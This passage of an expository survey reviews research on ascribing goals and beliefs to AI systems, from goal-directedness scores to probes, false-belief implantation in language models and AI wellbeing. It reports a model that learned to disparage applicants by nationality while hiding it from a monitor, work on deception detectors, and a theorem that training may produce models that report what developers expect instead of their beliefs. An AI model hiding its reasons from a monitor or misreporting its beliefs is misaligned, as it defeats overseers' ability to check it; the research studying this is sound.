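The difference of 6.9 in the second row means odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle was an agent. The third row favours the agent explanation even more strongly. The triangle took a poor route, but the balloon was hard to reach, so even a clumsy approach was good evidence of a goal. In the fourth row, Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its mind occasionally. Without this, the agent explanation would have scored 92.1, and the triangle would have counted as a device.

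The last row shows that the method can strongly favor one explanation even when both are poor. Guessing that all four moves were equally likely at every step would have scored 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6. Both explanations did worse than that, yet the method still gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device. To tell whether either explanation is any good, the observer has to look at the scores themselves.

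The results also depend on which goals and rules the observer allows. In another experiment, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the method clearly favoured the device explanation. Orseau and colleagues noted that one might say the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but their list of goals contained only the four balloons. McGregor and colleagues argued that the method assumes well-defined classes of agents and devices, and their theorem shows why the choice of classes matters. If the list included a goal for every possible policy, and longer goals carried no penalty, the agent explanation could fit any deterministic behaviour perfectly.

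Orseau and colleagues considered including every computable device and every computable goal, with each extra bit of description halving the probability. One device would then be a program that takes a goal and works out how to pursue it. Combining this program with a goal turns any agent into a device whose description is longer by a fixed number of bits, so the advantage of the agent explanation can never exceed that number. They could avoid this by penalizing devices for the time they take to compute, but not agents for the time they take to plan. Almost everything might then look like an agent, so they proposed doubling the penalty on the length of goals. The need for such adjustments suggests that the probabilities for borderline cases mean little, although adjustments of this size would not change the result for a program like AlphaGo.

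These experiments were mostly about goals. The agents knew the whole grid, so they never had a false belief about where a balloon was. The general theory does let an agent start out uncertain about its environment and learn.

### Comparing a goal with chance

Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), later tried to extend these results beyond small grids by experimenting in more complex environments and examining the systems' inner workings as well as their behaviour.

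MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, dropped the device explanation and compared each goal with random guessing. In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction available to someone who knows that the mouse is pursuing cheese imperfectly is that it will go the right way 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the average advantage of this prediction over a coin toss is:

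(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0, which avoids the problem with the random triangle. The score is also 0 for any goal the system's actions can't affect, and lower for goals that are easy to achieve, since success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

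MacDermott and colleagues recognised that an observer can always invent a goal to fit a system's behaviour. If the goal can refer to the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, much as in McGregor's theorem. They avoid this by having the observer define goals only in terms of other things, such as where the cheese ends up. This excludes the reversed thermostat's invented goal of heating hot rooms, but the problem returns if the environment keeps a record of the actions. If a program writes everything it does to a log file, an observer could ascribe to it the goal of producing exactly that log.

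A system's score may also be misleadingly low if the system is pursuing something the observer has not thought to measure. The score reflects only the situations the system actually gets into, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argued that no such measure can be objective. If every route through a maze leads the mouse into a black hole, the mouse counts as a collector of black holes only under some models of its choices, and the observer picks the model. A mouse that reaches the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and an observer could keep adding conditions indefinitely. They concluded that these scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025),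 in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, similarly argued that agency can only be measured relative to a frame of reference.

Orseau and colleagues would probably agree, since they called their own definition relative. The observer, however, controls only part of the result. She chooses which goals to consider, how heavily to penalize long ones, and what to measure, but she can't then choose how well each goal predicts what the system does next. If she says that a scheduler wants every job to run once, and it runs the same job twice although its records show the first run, she has to explain the mistake or give up the ascription. With the imagined world from McGregor's proof, she could instead add the second run to the list of things the scheduler had to do.

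## Trained neural networks as a test case

When an engineer says that a scheduler believes a job has run, she can usually find the bit that records this, because a programmer put it there. Training a neural network adjusts its weights, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs score well, and no programmer writes in beliefs or labels the resulting numbers. McCarthy expected ascribed beliefs to be close to what the designer had in mind, but a network's designer usually has no particular beliefs in mind.

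Language models also produce sentences, which may not match whatever guides their behavior. By McCarthy's criterion, an observer should count these sentences among the model's beliefs unless the observer also ascribes to it a goal that involves lying. This criterion is hard to apply to language models because they are trained first to predict text that people have written and then to produce text that people rate highly, and both stages can reward false sentences.

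Researchers can read every number in a network, change any of them, and run the network again on the same input, which they cannot do with people.

### Belief states in a small transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for beliefs in a transformer, the type of network used in language models. They trained it on sequences from hidden Markov models. In these, a hidden state changes step by step, and each change emits a symbol, or token. An ideal observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens will keep a probability for each hidden state and update it by Bayes' rule:

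η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ)

Here η is the list of probabilities before token x, and η′ is the list after it. Each entry of the matrix Tₓ is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while emitting x.

One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle should have these beliefs:

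| Tokens so far | A 0 is due | A 1 is due | A random digit is due | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third and fourth rows give the same prediction for the next token but contain different beliefs. After "0, 1", the token after next is certain to be 0, while after "1, 0" the probability that it is 0 is only 1/4. Training tests a transformer only on the next token, so it might not have distinguished the two beliefs.

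The main experiment used a process with three hidden states, for which the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The researchers recorded 64 activations from the last layer for every possible input, then used linear regression to find the formula that best converted them into the ideal probabilities of the three states. The resulting points reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. A formula fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point in the centre of the triangle.

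Another process had 36 distinct belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. The last layer did not preserve all the differences between these states, but the activations of all the layers together did. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between the ideal beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

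The regression formula is a very short interpretation map. An observer could also assign Bayesian beliefs to Block's lookup table, but only by listing a belief for every conversation. Here, 195 coefficients cover every input, including inputs not used to fit them. This is good evidence that the beliefs are a real pattern in the network, but weaker evidence that the network uses them, because a regression can find information that has no effect on the output. However, Shai and colleagues found that networks with more faithful belief states made better predictions.

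### Approximate updating and worlds with parts

Bayes' rule takes tokens in order, and each update starts from the result of the last. A transformer instead handles all the tokens in parallel, using a mechanism called attention to combine information from earlier positions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in a one-layer transformer adds up a separate correction for each earlier token, as if that token were the only one observed.

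In the repeating example, adding separate corrections after "1, 1" would give a probability of 2/3 that a 0 is due and 1/3 that a random digit is due. Bayes' rule makes the 0 certain, so the rest of the layer has to correct the result. In the trained network, the activations just after attention formed a fractal with the wrong shape, while the final activations had the right one. Piotrowski and colleagues derived this intermediate shape from their theory, along with the rate at which a token's influence fades with distance. An observer who looked only at the activations just after attention would conclude that the network does not follow Bayes' rule, so it matters which activations she treats as carrying the belief.

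Keeping exact beliefs becomes impractical when the world has many parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into a single stream with 432 kinds of token. Nothing in the data showed that there were five processes. Joint beliefs, which cover every combination of hidden states, would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about each process need only 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations fell to about 10, whereas joint beliefs would have needed 135 to reach the same threshold. Larger networks with enough room for joint beliefs gave similar results.

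The researchers then made the processes depend on each other in a way that separate beliefs about each process could not capture. Early in training, the network still treated the processes as independent, which made its predictions worse. It only gradually added dimensions to represent the dependence. A person might reason similarly if they had a view about each of two sensors but had never considered whether the sensors fail together.

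Simplex, the research organization behind much of this work, reported in July 2025 on data that would take infinitely many ordinary hidden states to generate, but only a few states of a more general kind related to quantum theory. Networks trained on this data represented the more general states. In such a case, the regression still recovers the information needed to predict the future, but that information is no longer a set of probabilities for hidden possibilities, so it is less clear that "belief" is the right word.

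All these experiments used artificial data from processes the researchers designed. Nobody knows the hidden process behind human writing, so researchers can't calculate the ideal beliefs and look for them in a commercial language model.

### What a capable agent must have learned

An observer can also start from behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out from its policy how its environment responds to actions. The observer gives the agent its goals, so she does not have to infer them along with its beliefs.

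She uses goals that offer a choice. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and she wants to learn this probability from a robot without touching the button. She tells the robot to achieve either at most k openings or more than k over a long series of presses, and its first action shows which it is attempting. A competent robot will attempt at most k openings when k is large and more than k when k is small, switching when k is about 30% of the presses.

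Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, n the greatest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.1 has at least 90% of the best possible agent's chance of achieving any such goal. The error in the observer's estimate is then at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.07. The bound shrinks as n grows, so even an agent that often fails must have learned a great deal about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals. It may still know little about rare events, because an error of this size would be large relative to their probability.

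Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, however long it was trained, so the theorem provided no guarantee for these agents. The procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

They also proved that the procedure can't work for an agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent can be optimal whatever the probabilities are, so no one can infer the probabilities from its choices.

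The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of a finite environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions about the agent and shows that the agent only needs to handle goals that combine two alternatives.

Even so, the theorem is about what the agent has learned, and Richens and colleagues made no claim about what it knows or whether it plans with this information. The procedure recovers the true environment, so it can't reveal a false belief. They noted that it would recover the agent's own picture of the world, true or false, if the observer assumed that the agent acted nearly optimally according to that picture. But an observer who assumes this has already assumed that the agent has such a picture. Virgo and colleagues suggested that interpretation maps could provide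 a theoretical basis for extracting models in this way.

### Four standards for a belief in a language model

Some critics argue that a language model can't know anything because all it does is predict the next word. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet people keep track of some truths because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. A model might likewise keep track of which sentences are true because this helps it predict text.

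Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking for such beliefs inside the model, because in 2024 a model's behaviour gave little evidence of them. A person will bet on what she believes, but there was no reason to think that a model cared about winning. The usual tool is a probe, a small program that takes some of the model's activations while it processes a sentence and predicts whether the model treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief, each of which a model can meet to some degree.

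**Accuracy** requires the probe's answers to be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to be right. Otherwise the beliefs would not help explain why the model performs well. But many other properties correlate with truth in any test set, such as being easy to check online or being what most Westerners believe. One set of probes scored over 80% on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected a property that correlates with truth only in positive sentences.

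**Coherence** requires the beliefs to fit together. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. A researcher can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model should not believe both. Coherence is not enough either, since the opinions of most Westerners might also be fairly coherent.

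**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading beliefs to work for cities, numbers and every other subject. Herrmann and Levinstein mentioned weak evidence against this. Even among sentences about cities, the pattern of activations that distinguished true sentences from false ones seemed to differ between positive and negative phrasings. They treated uniformity partly as a practical requirement, which better tools might make easier to meet.

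**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Suppose a researcher changes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the probe classifies the sentence as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper to someone going out in the rain, it was probably using that representation. Such experiments have changed models' answers to simple true-or-false questions. They are harder to interpret on other tasks, because a true belief is as useful for deceiving people as for informing them.

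Herrmann and Levinstein left open how beliefs should change over time, which was the main test in the work on interpretation maps. They also accepted that models might have nothing that meets the four standards, in which case they thought ascribing beliefs to the models would not be very useful.

### Planting a false belief

One way to test these standards is to give a model a belief it would not otherwise have and see how far the belief spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a rival tour, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

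The researchers tried to make a model believe a false fact in three ways: stating it in a prompt, editing the weights thought to store the true fact, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents that took the false fact for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. To test whether a model believed that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. They also told it that it had been trained on something false, and had another model argue with it for four turns.

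Editing the weights worked badly throughout. Prompted models used the false fact in their work but often gave it up under pressure. Models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes argued for it to their opponent. In a separate test of a reasoning model, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Models held the absurd facts less firmly. For example, a model trained to believe the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A yes or no answer to whether the model believes the law would be misleading, much as it would be for a person who partly fits Schwitzgebel's pattern for a belief.

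The internal evidence was mixed too. The researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and confirmed that it worked on other sets of simple statements, which is some evidence for uniformity. For most subjects, it classified the planted facts as true and the real ones as false. But it also did so for prompted models, whose beliefs did not hold up under questioning. Either the prompt changed the belief until someone challenged it, or the probe detected something other than belief, such as what the model was temporarily treating as true.

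A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true facts planted in it. New probes, trained to separate true statements from false ones across many subjects, detected most of the false facts. They missed the most plausible ones, including every false event dated after the model's original training data ended. Slocum and colleagues warned that a probe might detect a planted fact without the model disbelieving it. For example, the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe could be responding to those words.

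Training a new model for each fact takes a lot of compute. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one small model to believe whatever false fact appeared between special markers in its prompt. They trained it on thousands of invented facts, each stated in the prompt and followed by documents that assumed it was true, then tested it on facts it had not seen. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, 9% of responses met this standard before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

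The starting figure is low partly because of the definition. Before training, when the model's answers agreed with a fact, they nearly always named its source. A traveller who says "according to the timetable, the train leaves at nine" may well believe it. The measure is a better test of whether a model treats a fact as part of its own general knowledge than of whether it believes the fact at all.

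The new beliefs were also easier to dislodge than those instilled by separate training. Sutradhar and Roger tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt. This raised the scores, but they noted that it also made them harder to trust, so they decoded the model's activations into words as it answered. Words like "false" and "wrong" came up often when the original model faced a false fact, but rarely when the trained model did. This makes it less likely that the trained model was only pretending. They said that by "believes" they meant "behaves as if it believes".

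### Beliefs that change during a conversation

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but the text it works from grows with every exchange. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measured how this affects the opinions models express. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety. Grok 4's political views shifted by 27.2% after it read texts arguing for the opposing position. The researchers also gave models tasks in which choosing a particular tool implied a particular belief, to look for changes in behaviour as well as in stated beliefs.

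These figures show that the models' opinions are unstable, but not that the models updated badly. A person who reads good arguments against her views ought to change some of them, and moral and political questions have no agreed answers to check the result against. A stronger test would compare the effects of good arguments and equally long bad ones.

The results also mean that the question "what does GPT-5 believe?" is incomplete unless it specifies a state. McCarthy's B(s,p) always refers to a state, and a language model's state includes the conversation so far. A model without a separate memory returns to its starting state in each new conversation, so it loses any beliefs it formed in the previous one.

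Researchers often try to catch a model lying by finding a prompt that makes it contradict something it said elsewhere, then labeling the second statement a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that the prompt may have changed the model's belief, in which case both statements were honest. The model may also have taken the prompt as a request to play a character.

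A model's beliefs may have little to do with why it misleads someone. The paper gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that whining gives its owner a false belief, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Observing what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical could help distinguish these explanations.

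A similar question arises about a model trained to summarize loan applications. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have had a habit of writing harshly about some people. The paper recommends changing the situation in small ways and checking whether the model acts as it would if it had the beliefs each change should produce. This is slow work, and the paper expresses doubt that researchers yet had enough clear cases of deception to test a lie detector on.

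### Training a model to report what it believes

Developers could try to train a model to report its beliefs instead of searching for them. This is most useful, and most difficult, when the model knows something that the developers can't check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that rewarding good answers can't guarantee success, even if the developers make no mistakes during training.

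Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports do not mention sunshine, so the developers have to judge answers about sunshine from the other measurements. If their judgements are correct throughout training, an honest model, which reports its own belief about the sunshine, will get full marks, and so will a model that reports what the developers would conclude from the measurements. But if someone puts a heater next to the thermometer on a cloudy day, and both models know about it but the developers do not, the honest model will say it is cloudy and the other will say it is sunny.

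The theorem says that if a training method considers only behaviour, and has no preference between agents that perform equally well, it may produce the second kind of model. The proof assumes that:

- the agent's beliefs take the form of a model of what causes what
- the agent makes the best possible use of this model, and adapts perfectly when conditions change
- the reward depends only on things the developers can observe.

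Real networks do not meet the second condition, and for a less capable network, reporting its own belief might be easier than imitating the developers' reasoning. The theorem also does not show how often training would go wrong. It does rule out certainty that training will go right, which is a serious limitation if a single dishonest model could do great harm.

The theorem does not cover methods that look inside the network, which is a reason to work on probes. But training a probe on examples labelled by people leaves much the same ambiguity. If every label is correct, "true" and "what the labellers would call true" fit the examples equally well. Herrmann and Levinstein's concern about what most Westerners believe is a version of this problem. Testing how the model uses each representation might distinguish the two, if changing one affected the model's actions and changing the other affected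 only its predictions about people.

### From belief to wellbeing

Some philosophers think a system's beliefs and desires could give people moral reasons to treat it well. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argued that some existing AI systems may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them in a way that matters morally. They based their case on language agents, which combine a language model with a store of memories and plans. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the residents and asked what they would like to do at the party.

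Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first argue that these agents have beliefs and desires. On dispositional accounts that require only the right patterns of action and thought, the agent has them because it is disposed to do what would bring the party about. It also has them on Dennett's account, because without the party it would be hard to explain why the agent had all those conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then apply theories of wellbeing. On one popular theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied, so an agent with desires could do well or badly even if it felt nothing. On other theories, wellbeing depends on pleasure, or on a list of goods such as knowledge and achievement. They did not claim to have proved their conclusion, but thought that the uncertainty alone should change how people treat these systems.

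Their best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a sentence in its memory file, and their best candidate for a desire is a sentence beginning "You desire that". In this respect the agent resembles McCarthy's advice taker, with a neural network in place of the rules of inference. Anyone can open the file and read what the agent wants. It is harder to argue that the network itself has beliefs and desires, since the argument would have to rely on probes and behaviour.

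The main objection is that nothing can go well or badly for a system that has no conscious experience. Some theories also question whether such a system has desires or beliefs at all. If desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, an agent without feelings has no desires. On Schwitzgebel's account, belief includes dispositions to have experiences, so such an agent would be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that if intelligent aliens arrived, people could tell that the aliens had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious. This example is persuasive about belief and desire, but it does not answer the main objection, because it does not show that satisfying an unconscious desire is good for anyone.

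Other writers stop at the first step. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish "as-if" descriptions, which a system's performance can support, from claims that it really understands or experiences anything. They warn that fluent language gives a strong impression of a mind even when there is little evidence of one, much as people see faces in clouds. They add that crediting a system with agency does not imply that it has experiences or welfare.

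List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes talk of agency more seriously. He would call an AI system an agent if there are good explanatory reasons to view it as one. He applies the same test to people, who are also made of mindless parts. He keeps Dennett's method but reinterprets it, because many people would object to a theory that seems to make agency depend on the interpreter.

The same objection is more pressing for wellbeing, because different observers can ascribe different goals that fit the same behaviour. If satisfying ascribed desires were enough for wellbeing, McCarthy's thermostat would be doing well whenever the room was at 70°F, and a system could be thriving according to one observer and miserable according to another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can exclude the thermostat by requiring, as they say Dennett does, that beliefs and desires explain a system better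 than its mechanism would. They would still have to show which, if any, of the desires that fit a large network's behaviour are its own.
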